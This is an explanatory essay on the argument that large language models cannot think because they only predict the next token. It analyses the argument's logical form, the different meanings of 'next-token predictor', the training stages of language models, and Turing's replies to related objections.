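# From "it only predicts tokens" to "it cannot think": the logical form of the argument

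## What is the argument from token prediction, and what would make it valid?

The argument from token prediction, in its usual form, is that a large language model only predicts the next token, so it cannot think. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which they read and write text. Journalists, novelists and philosophers have all argued in roughly this way, though sometimes they deny that the models can reason, understand or be conscious, rather than that they can think.

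The argument belongs to a wider dispute between two camps, which *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls deflationists and inflationists. Deflationists hold that every attribution of a mind or a mental state to a language model is a mistake, while inflationists hold that at least some are correct. Most people in the dispute take a position on one capacity at a time, so the same person can be an inflationist about belief and a deflationist about consciousness.

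### How a language model produces text

A user's message reaches the model as a sequence of tokens. The word "strawberry", for instance, may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model, a large network of numerical weights, turns the sequence into a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. In symbols, if t₁, …, tₙ are the tokens so far, the output is

p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ),

the probability of each candidate for the next place given everything before it. Any system that does this is a next-token predictor, and the letter T will abbreviate "is a next-token predictor".

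A separate and much simpler step then picks one token from the list. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes the options. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. More often, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The program appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

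Suppose the text so far is "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The model might give "Neil" a probability of 0.95 and "Buzz" 0.01, and spread the remaining 0.04 over all other tokens (these numbers are invented). The program picks "Neil" and appends it. On the next pass, "Armstrong" gets nearly all the probability. The loop continues until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

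### The two stages of training

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that comes next. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. The error is 1.39 if p was 0.25, 0.69 if p was 0.5, and zero if p was 1. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

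A base model, which has only been through pretraining, does little but continue text. Kelsey Piper demonstrates this with GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). When she typed in a question about who was president in 1880, the model continued her sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. Piper says this is because, in ordinary prose, more detail tends to follow a fragment like hers, and an answer seldom does.

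Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers train it to follow instructions and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, the answers receive scores, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more probable. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, say the scores can come from human judgments or from fixed rules (a check that a sum is correct would be an example). They conclude that it is now often simply false to say that a language model is trained only to predict the next token. They also grant that, when they wrote, pretraining still used the vast majority of the data and computing power.

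People disagree about how much each stage contributes. Piper credits post-training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour that users see, but that looks too strong. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, observed in his talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024) that GPT-4 seemed smarter than GPT-3, and GPT-3 smarter than GPT-2, even before any reinforcement learning. He said the biggest differences between them were in computing power and data.

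Post-training does not change the loop. A finished chatbot still takes in tokens and outputs probabilities, so it is still T in the sense above. One of Piper's readers made this objection in the comments under her article. Piper and the reader may both be right, since "next-token predictor" can refer to a model's training, the form of its output, or the computation inside it.

### The argument in its critics' words

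Tyler Austin Harper made the argument in *The Atlantic* in June 2025. As quoted in *The Argument*, he says language models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word is likely to come next. Elsewhere in the essay, he also denies that they understand or feel. In the quoted sentence, he presents guessing and thinking as alternatives but gives no reason why a system could not do one by doing the other.

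Gleb Lisikh makes the argument more bluntly in *The AI reasoning myth*, an opinion piece for the *Western Standard*. He says that models "predict the next word, then the next" and do not think. By thinking he means reasoning, especially reasoning that can separate true from false, and he holds that larger models will not acquire it because their "core trick" of word prediction never changes. He gives another reason as well, which is that a conclusion deserves trust only if someone reached it by deduction or observation, and language models do neither.

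The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues argue more carefully for a related conclusion. They deny that current text-only models perform abduction, which is inference from an effect to a probable cause, as when someone finds the lawn wet and supposes that it rained. A model asked why a car might not start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then settle on the battery. Floridi and colleagues hold that the model is reproducing a pattern common in its training text and does not understand cars. They also deny that such models have understanding in general. Token prediction is only one of their grounds; they add that nothing connects the model's words to the physical world, and that the model has no means of its own to check an answer.

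In June 2026, also in *The Atlantic*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that chatbots are not conscious. Toohey (2026) summarises his argument in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. A model given the opening of a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write the dialogue, and nobody supposes that this creates two conscious men. Chiang claims that nothing fundamental changes when the characters are a helpful chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's lines. He concludes that the chatbot is as fictional as the Caesar in the dialogue. Like Harper, he starts from how the text is produced, but he also relies on a comparison with fictional characters, which Harper's sentence does not. A reader could accept Chiang's whole argument and still believe that the model reasons well about tax law.

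Aaronson calls the general pattern "Justaism", from "just a". People say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, or "justa" gigantic autocomplete, and conclude that fears about powerful AI are science fiction. He objects that they confuse the question of what AI systems will be able to do with the question of whether the systems "truly think". A person can consistently believe that AI will be powerful but won't truly think, or the reverse. When someone on his blog said that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation. The joke is effective on the question of what AI will do, but it doesn't help answer whether AI thinks.

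Hussain and his co-authors borrowed the name for people who deny that language models have cognition (their umbrella word for thought, reasoning and understanding) because the models are "just" some simple thing, without saying which essential capacity is missing or showing that it is missing. On a companion web page they collected examples from the research literature and from public scientific discussion, including claims that the models are merely "stochastic" or "statistical auto-complete" tools. They sort the examples into two kinds, "it's just a next-token predictor" and "it's just a machine". The first is more frequent and more explicit, and they answer it partly by comparison with human evolution. They did not survey critics, so the collection shows that people make the argument but not how many do.

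They also exempt some opponents. John Searle (1980) and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) give substantive reasons, based on the difference between manipulating symbols and grasping what they mean, so their arguments do not count as Justaism. By that test Harper's sentence counts, the paper by Floridi and his co-authors does not, and Lisikh falls in between. The name is pejorative, and calling a view by it does not refute the view, which requires examining whether the conclusion follows.

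### What it takes for a conclusion to follow

In logic, an argument is a set of premises and a conclusion. It is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. "Every shop in this street closes on Sundays; the bakery is in this street; so the bakery closes on Sundays" is valid even if the bakery actually opens on Sundays. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, as in "Every month has at least 28 days; February is a month; so February has at least 28 days."

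An argument is invalid if it has a counterexample, a possible case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. "Anna owns a car, so she drives to work" is invalid even if Anna does drive to work, because she could own a car and cycle instead.

Many arguments depend on a conditional, a statement of the form "if P then Q", such as "if it snows, the school stays shut". Someone who asserts this rules out the combination of snow and an open school, but does not predict snow. People often confuse two notions related to conditionals, sufficiency and necessity. A is sufficient for B if everything that has A has B, as living in Lyon is sufficient for living in France. A is necessary for B if nothing has B without A. Holding a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, but it is not sufficient, because most tickets lose.

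Modus ponens and modus tollens are valid forms of argument from conditionals. Modus ponens has the form "if P then Q; P; so Q". For example, if the kettle is whistling, the water is boiling; the kettle is whistling; so the water is boiling. Modus tollens has the form "if P then Q; not Q; so not P". For example, if Paul caught the last train, he is home by now; he is not home; so he did not catch it. Denying the antecedent resembles modus tollens but is invalid, and some people find it in the argument from token prediction.

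Validity is a strict standard, and plenty of sensible reasoning does not meet it. A wet lawn is a decent reason to believe that it rained, even though a sprinkler could have wet it instead. The strict standard is the right one for the critics quoted above, because they claim more than that language models probably don't think. Harper writes "cannot", and Lisikh holds that scale will never help.

### The missing premise

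Let m be a particular language model and let C abbreviate "can think". Where a critic denies something narrower, such as reasoning, C can stand for that. The bare argument is:

m is T.
Therefore m is not C.

There are four combinations to consider.

| Is m a next-token predictor? | Can m think? | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | False |
| Yes | No | True | True |
| No | Yes | False | False |
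| No | No | False | True |

The first row is the counterexample. The argument is valid only if that row is impossible, and the premise doesn't rule it out. The premise describes what goes into m and what comes out, not what thinking requires. A critic may well reply that the first row is impossible given what thinking is. That may be true, but it is a second claim that the critic has to state and defend.

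The simplest way to fill the gap is the exclusion premise: no next-token predictor can think. In notation, ∀x (Tx → ¬Cx), or "for every x, if x is T then x is not C". Applied to m, it gives a case of modus ponens:

If m is T, then m is not C.
m is T.
Therefore m is not C.

The conclusion now follows, but the added premise is very strong. It makes being a next-token predictor sufficient for being unable to think, for every possible predictor of any size and internal design, so one thinking predictor would refute it. If the premise covered only most predictors, the argument would be invalid, because m may be an exception. A critic could instead assert the conditional for m alone: if m is a next-token predictor, then m cannot think. That would make the argument valid, but the conditional only restates the original inference, so anyone who doubted the inference would doubt the conditional for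 the same reason.

A critic can also reach the conclusion by modus tollens, using some property N that thinking is supposed to require: if m could think, m would have N; m lacks N; so m cannot think. Bender and her co-authors took something like this route in their 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper. Grzankowski and colleagues report them as holding that text from a language model has no communicative intention behind it, and that its apparent meaning is therefore the reader's illusion. The appeals to grounding and checking in Floridi's paper, and to deduction and observation in Lisikh's, have the same form. In these arguments, token prediction is at most the reason for believing the premise that m lacks N.

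A strong enough premise can make an argument valid, but the premise may still be false. For example, the strongest form of the objection "it's just a machine" makes cognition a human capacity by definition. Hussain and colleagues concede that the resulting argument is valid, but they find the definition too restrictive to be useful. They point to research on animals, where scientists found it fruitful to extend concepts such as emotion and self-awareness beyond humans.

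An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. "Whales live in the sea; therefore whales are not fish" has a true premise and a true conclusion, but it is invalid because sharks live in the sea and are fish. Showing that the argument is invalid does not show that whales are fish. Their anatomy and descent, which are not among the argument's premises, show that they are mammals. The bare argument from token prediction has the same form. Language models may be unable to think for reasons that the bare argument leaves out, and identifying the missing premise does not establish whether they can think.

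## What does it mean to say that a system is just a next-token predictor?

Much of the disagreement between Piper and her reader comes from the different meanings of "next-token predictor". On the training reading, a next-token predictor is a system that its developers optimised to predict text. On the output reading, it is a system that emits one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. On the mechanism reading, it is a system that does nothing richer than match word statistics.

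### The training reading

Pretraining fits this reading exactly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that a base model learns "exactly one skill: predict the next token". Post-training fits it less well, especially reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a recipe that includes reinforcement learning as the "standard paradigm".

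Suppose a web page in the training text contains the error "17 × 24 = 406". Pretraining on that page makes the wrong answer slightly more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer against the correct one, 408, and a response that ends in 406 earns no reward, however common the error is. Garrin McGoldrick makes the same contrast with chess in an article summarised by Downes (2026). One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another picks the move most likely to win, and has learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

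*DéjàQ* (2026) gives the goal of this kind of training in symbols. The procedure adjusts the model to maximise the average, over its own responses y to a task x, of

r(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 otherwise, and π is the model's current probabilities over whole responses. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far those probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref. The number β sets how heavily that movement counts against the model. Unlike the pretraining error, the formula contains no "actual next token" for the model to match.

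The reference model still matters a great deal. The probabilities that maximise the formula are proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β), so every correct response gains the same factor over every wrong one. If the reference model answered correctly one time in ten and β were 0.2, the factor would be e⁵, or about 148, and the ideal trained model would answer correctly about 94 per cent of the time. It would do this by giving correct responses more often, all of which the reference model could already give. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) suggests that some actual training may work largely this way, but also cites evidence that models given prolonged reinforcement learning solve tasks on which the base model fails even after very many attempts.

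Some training recipes then bring prediction back in a new form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then using on-policy distillation, in which one model learns to match another's token probabilities. This is prediction of a sort, but the model is now learning to predict another model's behaviour instead of a person's writing.

"The developers trained it to predict text" is true of a current chatbot but leaves out part of its training. Even with a complete account of the training, a critic would still have to argue from how the system came about to what it can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this step confuses levels of optimisation.

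### The output reading

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that a language model "repeatedly samples the next token", and this remains true of almost every chatbot after post-training. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *next token prediction is a misleading term*, mentions diffusion models as an exception because they do not output tokens in sequence. These models are less popular for chatbots.

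The trouble with the output reading is that it is true of too much. The reason is the chain rule of probability, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the probability of A and B together, divided by the probability of A (provided that this is not zero). Rearranged, p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B | A). If A is the first token of a text and B the second, then

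p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁).

Now let A be the first two tokens and B the third:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁, x₂) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

Each further token adds one more factor, so for a text of any length

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to n.

*LABOR-LLM* (2024), a study that uses language models to represent occupations, relies on this rule to calculate the probability of a longer sequence from next-token predictions. Anyone who knows the probability of each whole text can also work in reverse and find the next-token probabilities by division. The derivation does not involve computers or neural networks, so the rule holds for any source of text.

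Suppose a typist ends 50 per cent of her messages with "see you soon", 30 per cent with "see you Friday" and 20 per cent with "call me Friday". Her next-word probabilities are as follows.

| Words so far | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| (none) | "see" 0.8, "call" 0.2 |
| see | "you" 1 |
| see you | "soon" 0.625, "Friday" 0.375 |
| call | "me" 1 |
| call me | "Friday" 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the words in the first phrase gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.625 = 0.5, which is the right figure. A program that drew one word at a time from this table alone would produce the three closings exactly as often as she does. But she may choose the whole phrase before she starts typing, or she may type "see you" and only then think about when. The table is the same in both cases, so we cannot determine from it which is true, or whether she thinks at all.

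*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states that producing a document by repeated next-token prediction is "statistically equivalent to full document generation". The equivalence is only statistical. The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a machine can work them out with a reasonable amount of computation.

A language model outputs a list of probabilities and the typist does not, but this is a difference in the format of the output. Imagine a room with a thousand exact duplicates of her. A clerk shows each of them the same unfinished message, counts the words they type next, and reports the proportions. The room takes in tokens and outputs probabilities for the next one, so it is T by the strict definition, yet the people in it are still thinking. On the output reading, then, T excludes things that produce no text, such as stones,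 and very little else.

This also bears on an argument by Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, that fine-tuning changes little. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) wrote that a model tuned on human preferences is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only slightly skewed, and is equivalent to an untuned model whose training text included plenty of writing that the raters approved of. But any source of text, including the typist, is equivalent in this sense to a predictor trained perfectly on that source's own output. The equivalence therefore makes the tuned model a predictor only in a sense in which the typist is one too.

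### The mechanism reading

Harper's remark about "statistically informed guesses" is a claim about what happens inside a language model. The best-known definition from the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes, is also a claim of this kind. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data.

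The simplest system that could be called just a next-token predictor would count how often each word follows each other word in a large body of text and use those counts to pick the next word. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) say in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a language model that looked only at the preceding token would be poor at answering questions and telling stories, and might be a mere next-token predictor. Actual models draw on many earlier tokens at once.

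Counting does not work for contexts of that length. Commercial models typically have vocabularies of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *LABOR-LLM*. Even with 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, while pretraining covers tens of trillions of tokens, or on the order of 10¹³. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any training text. A prompt of a few sentences has usually never occurred before, so there are no continuations to count.

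In Shanahan's example, a prompt follows "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", then ends with "crick, crack". The most likely continuation is "cruck". He calls this pattern completion and denies that a language model works by cutting and pasting fragments of its training text.

The mechanism reading is false of large language models if "matching word statistics" means looking up frequencies. If the phrase means any process that produces good probabilities for the next word, the reading is true, but it is the same as the output reading. An intermediate version worth arguing about is that the model's computations track regularities among words and represent nothing about the things the words stand for. That may be true or false of a given model. The form of the model's output and the formula for its training error cannot settle which, so researchers test it with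 experiments on the model's internals.

### Where the argument changes its meaning

Equivocation is the mistake of using a word in different senses in different premises of an argument. An example is the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises are true if "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second, but then the conclusion doesn't follow, and a crow's feather is a counterexample to it.

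The argument from token prediction, with the exclusion premise added, can fail in the same way:

m is a next-token predictor (output reading).
No next-token predictor (mechanism reading) can think.
Therefore m cannot think.

In symbols, the premises are T_out(m) and ∀x (T_mech(x) → ¬C(x)). The argument resembles the valid one set out earlier, but T_out(m) is not an instance of T_mech(x), so ¬C(m) does not follow. The critic needs a further premise, that m is also T in the mechanism sense. The typist emits tokens one at a time without matching word statistics, so the critic cannot infer this premise from T_out(m) and needs evidence about m in particular.

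Keeping to one reading throughout removes the equivocation. It does not make both premises easy to accept.

| Reading | "m is T" | "No T can think" |
|---|---|---|
| Training | True of pretraining, incomplete for current chatbots | Needs an argument from how a system came about to what it can do |
| Output | True | False, since the room of typists is T |
| Mechanism | In dispute, and false if it means looking up frequencies | Plausible, at least if thinking means understanding |

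The comment under Piper's article shows how easily the switch happens. The reader declared Harper correct because all language models at all stages are next-token predictors, which he called an objective fact. That is a fact on the output reading, but it does not establish Harper's claim that the models guess and do not think. The reader also said that almost all the information in a chatbot comes from its base model. This is a better reason, but it concerns where the information came from, not what the model does with it.

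In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) describes a related confusion between the objective of pretraining and the abilities of the finished model. He agrees that current models are conditional next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level". By this he means that they output probabilities and that developers trained them to do so, so quoting him in support of the mechanism reading would misrepresent him. He credits the models with a functional kind of understanding in limited domains, but denies that they have human-like understanding or consciousness.

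### "Just", and the difference between reducing and denying

The word "just" adds "and nothing more" to a description, and what it rules out depends on the alternatives that the speaker has in mind. A doctor who says "it's just a cold" is ruling out pneumonia, not sneezing. "It's just a next-token predictor" might rule out a hidden employee who types the replies. That claim is true, but it has no bearing on whether the model thinks. If instead the speaker means to rule out thinking, the premise already contains the conclusion and cannot support it. (Nor is any real system strictly nothing but a predictor, since it must also have some size and internal design.)

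Grzankowski and colleagues ask why people who say that a system is "just" predicting tokens stop at that level of description. At a lower level, the machine is doing linear algebra, so one could say that it is just a number cruncher and has nothing to do with words, though nobody is tempted to. Their answer is that the system is a word predictor because developers tuned the arithmetic to predict words. But developers then tune the same system to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it is also a question answerer.

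They draw a comparison with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started to sell it as one and adapt it for play. They think WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker never redesigned it for that. The comparison depends on one theory of function, on which a thing's design history determines what its function is. It also falls well short of showing that a system thinks, since even a pocket calculator is designed to answer questions about sums. The number-cruncher case does show that a true low-level description need not displace a higher-level one.

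They also imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at telling people how to whisk an egg.

People also say of a language model that "its thinking is just token prediction". Taken literally, this identifies the model's thinking with a process, so it can be true only if the model does think. "Heat is just molecular motion" works the same way. Physicists reduced heat to the motion of molecules, which means they explained what heat consists in. They still believed that things are hot. Chemists, by contrast, eliminated phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. They concluded that it had never existed once oxygen explained burning better.

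A critic who wants to deny that a model thinks therefore needs a different claim, such as "what looks like its thinking is just token prediction". This resembles "the ghost was just a curtain", which does deny that there was a ghost. To decide whether a case is more like heat or more like the ghost, we have to compare the process with what the thing was supposed to be. Molecular motion explains why hot things melt butter and burn fingers, which is what people wanted heat to explain, but a curtain is not the dead person that the ghost was supposed to be. Whether token prediction can do what thinking does depends on what thinking is and on how the model makes its predictions, so we can't settle the question by adding the word "just".

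### Shanahan's clarification, and what "the model" refers to

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote Shanahan as someone who explicitly holds the "just next token predictors" view. It is easy to read his 2022 paper that way. Shanahan wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". His main example was the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. He argued that knowing the word "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though those words don't state a fact.

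The two kinds of knowledge are different, but that does not show that a system with the first must lack the second, since a good geography student has both. Shanahan relies mainly on another claim, that belief requires an ability to check one's words against the world, which the bare model lacks. That is an argument from a claimed necessary condition, and it could be right whatever "just" means. He also says that he is not arguing that a system based on a language model could never have beliefs, and that whether such systems can reason is harder to settle, because logic applies whatever the premises are about.

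Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) wrote that he did not endorse a reductionist view and wished he had worded his argument more carefully. He had been asking when it is appropriate to apply a word like "belief" to the models, and did not mean "really" and "just" as claims about their ultimate nature. He also said it would have been better to write that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it. The change matters because the chain rule lets us cast any written task as next-token prediction, including tasks that people think hard about.

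The clarification also separates the bare model from the systems built around it. The bare model is only the function from tokens to probabilities, and it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger program. With the sampling loop and a second loop that alternates between the user's turns and the replies, it becomes a simple conversational agent, and it then makes sense to speak of behaviour. Shanahan still would not say that such an agent has beliefs in the full sense, since it cannot, for instance, go and check whether a pot is full of water. But he thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as developers add images, then tools such as web search and code execution, and finally a robotic or simulated body.

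This affects the argument because "m" might stand for the bare function or for the whole product. "Next-token predictor" precisely describes the function. The product contains a next-token predictor, but what is true of a part need not be true of the whole. A car can steer, for example, although its engine cannot. Lin reports that GPT-4's factual accuracy on one test rose by between 32.6 and 49.0 per cent when researchers supplied it with retrieved documents. This doesn't show whether either version thinks, but it does show that facts about the bare model can be a poor guide to what the system can do.

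Current products are some way above the simple conversational agent on Shanahan's scale. In The Argument, Piper describes using Claude to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she told Claude that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude found the file, read the message and changed the code, and the game worked when she played through it again. Shanahan regards situations of this kind, in which someone finds something out and acts differently as a result, as the original setting for the word "belief". However, his examples involve people who share a physical world, and he puts systems with a body at the top of the scale.

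## When does the argument deny the antecedent?

The bare argument, "m is a next-token predictor, so m cannot think", contains no conditional, so it has no antecedent to deny. It can commit this fallacy only when someone adds a conditional, and the most tempting one concerns human beings. Everyone agrees that humans think, so a machine that worked as they do would presumably think as well. Let H abbreviate "works as human thinkers do", meaning that a system produces its answers by the kind of process humans use when they think. The argument then runs:

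If m is H, then m is C.
m is not H, since it predicts tokens.
Therefore m is not C.

In symbols, the premises are H → C and ¬H, and the conclusion is ¬C. The words "since it predicts tokens" are an argument for ¬H, and how good it is depends on how we read "next-token predictor". The argument fails on the output reading, because the typist in the earlier example also produces one token after another, and she works as human thinkers do. It is much better on the mechanism reading, but the critic then needs evidence about what m computes.

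Even if the critic has this evidence and ¬H is true, the conclusion does not follow. In the table below, a conditional counts as false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false.

| H | C | H → C | ¬H | ¬C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | False | False |
| True | False | False | False | True |
| False | True | True | True | False |
| False | False | True | True | True |

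Both premises are true in the last two rows. The conclusion is also true in the bottom row, but it is false in the row where H is false and C is true. That row describes a system that thinks by some process unlike ours. Because the premises allow for such a system, the argument is invalid even if none exists.

The mistake is easier to see with musical instruments. If an instrument is a violin, it has strings; a harp is not a violin; so a harp has no strings. Being a violin is sufficient for having strings, but it isn't necessary. Similarly, H → C means that working as humans do is sufficient for thinking. The conclusion would follow only if working as humans do were necessary for thinking.

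### The same mistake in a syllogism

The argument also has a version about classes of things:

All humans think.
No language model is human.
Therefore no language model thinks.

Here both premises are hard to dispute, and the argument no longer mentions token prediction. But if it worked, it would also show that dogs cannot think, since no dog is human. "All violins have strings; no harp is a violin; so no harp has strings" has the same form.

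Traditional logic calls the fault an illicit major. The major term of a syllogism is the predicate of its conclusion, here "things that think". A statement distributes a term if it makes a claim about everything the term applies to. "No language model thinks" distributes "things that think" because it excludes language models from the whole class of thinkers. "All humans think" does not, because it leaves open whether anything else thinks. The conclusion is about all thinkers, so it can't follow from a premise about only some of them.

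### The repair and its price

Reversing the conditional makes the argument valid:

If m is C, then m is H.
m is not H.
Therefore m is not C.

This is modus tollens. The row with H false and C true is no longer a counterexample, because C → H is false there. The corresponding change in the syllogism is from "all humans think" to "only humans think".

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) responds to a theological objection to machine thought that is an argument of the repaired kind. The objection holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no other animal and no machine, so no animal or machine can think. The argument is valid if "a function of the soul" means that only a soul can think. Turing replied that he could not accept any part of it, and he disputed its premises.

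The repaired argument relies on C → H, which is a much stronger claim than H → C. It requires every possible thinker, including animals and any intelligent aliens, to think by the kind of process humans use. Whether that is plausible depends on how broadly we describe the process. If it means only drawing conclusions from information, then perhaps every thinker does use it, but the critic can no longer assume that a token predictor does not. If it means the electrical and chemical activity of nerve cells, then a language model certainly lacks it, but a Martian with a different chemistry might also lack it and still be able to think. The critic needs one description of the process that makes both premises true, and those who defend a particular necessary condition, such as a body or communicative intention, are in effect looking for one.

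Turing raised the possibility that C → H is false when he asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He offered this as an objection to his own test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A man who pretended to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might likewise fail to pass for a man and yet think. Turing called the objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well.

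On that answer, success in the game counts in a machine's favour, but failure leaves open whether it thinks. So "if a machine passes the test, it thinks; this one failed; so it does not think" would also deny the antecedent. Turing raised the possibility of unfamiliar thinking as a question and had no example of it, but he would not have needed one to show that the argument from H → C is invalid.

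### Turing's argument from informality

Turing also discussed a clear case of the fallacy, in an argument that people are not machines. He accepted its starting premise, that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every circumstance. For example, there might be a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. One may decide that it is safest to stop, but that decision may well cause difficulty later.

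In Turing's reconstruction, his opponents argued that if a man had a definite set of rules of conduct to regulate his life, he would be no better than a machine. Since there are no such rules, they concluded, men cannot be machines. Turing doubted that anyone ever put the argument quite like this, but he believed that people relied on it all the same.

Let R stand for "lives by a definite set of rules of conduct" and M for "is a machine". The argument is then R → M; ¬R; therefore ¬M, which denies the antecedent. A machine that does not live by rules of conduct would be a counterexample.

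Turing himself diagnosed a different fault, writing that "the undistributed middle is glaring." The middle term of a syllogism appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. It is undistributed if neither premise covers everything the term applies to, as in "all cats are animals; all dogs are animals; so all dogs are cats". As a syllogism, the argument about rules is "everything that lives by rules of conduct is a machine; no man lives by rules of conduct; so no man is a machine". Both premises cover everything in the middle term, "things that live by rules of conduct", since all of them are machines and none of them are men. The middle term is therefore distributed by the textbook definition, and the fault is an illicit major.

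Turing's label fits if we rewrite the argument in negative terms. Everything that is not a machine lacks rules of conduct; every man lacks rules of conduct; so every man is something other than a machine. This has the same form as the argument about cats and dogs. Turing did not explain the label, so he may have had this rewriting in mind or used the name loosely, but the argument is invalid whichever name we use.

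Turing then looked for a better argument behind the bad one, and suspected that people were confusing rules of conduct with what he called laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing held that anything governed by such laws is some sort of machine, and that any such machine is governed by them. If L stands for "is governed by laws of behaviour", these claims are L → M and M → L. The conclusion ¬M follows from M → L and ¬L by modus tollens.

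The form is now valid, but ¬L is much harder to establish than ¬R was. Thinking briefly about traffic lights is enough to convince most people that no rule book covers every case. But we could find laws of behaviour only by scientific observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough and there were none. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. The program was completely regular, but an observer could fail to find the regularity, so failing to find laws of human behaviour would not show that there are none.

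Turing could grant his opponents the converse, M → L, because it is part of what he meant by a machine. But the argument about language models needs a defence of its reversed conditional, C → H, because few people would grant that it is part of what we mean by thinking.

### Why the form persuades

Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, quote Aristotle's remark that, because the ground is wet after rain, we suppose that if the ground is wet, it has been raining. Aristotle attributed this mistake to people taking the relation between the two to be reversible. Anyone who reverses the conditional in this way will also think it valid to argue that it hasn't rained, so the ground is dry, even though a garden hose could have wet it.

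In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described the tendency in everyday speech and named it conditional perfection. Their best-known example is "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." A listener will probably infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn, although the sentence does not literally mean this. The listener hears "if" as "if and only if", which turns H → C into H ↔ C. Since H ↔ C is false when H is false and C is true, the argument then has no counterexample. Someone who hears the premise this way and accepts the conclusion has reasoned correctly from a premise that the speaker may not have meant.

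Geis and Zwicky thought that conditionals generally invite this inference. In *Conditional Strengthening*, von Fintel (2001) argues that they do not. "If John quits, he will be replaced" doesn't suggest that John will keep his job forever if he stays. Even the lawn example is doubtful, because a child who wanted five dollars but hated mowing could sensibly ask about cleaning the garage instead. In another of von Fintel's examples, a student usually gets a C, and his aunt promises him five dollars if he gets a B on his next history test. He doesn't have to avoid an A to get the money.

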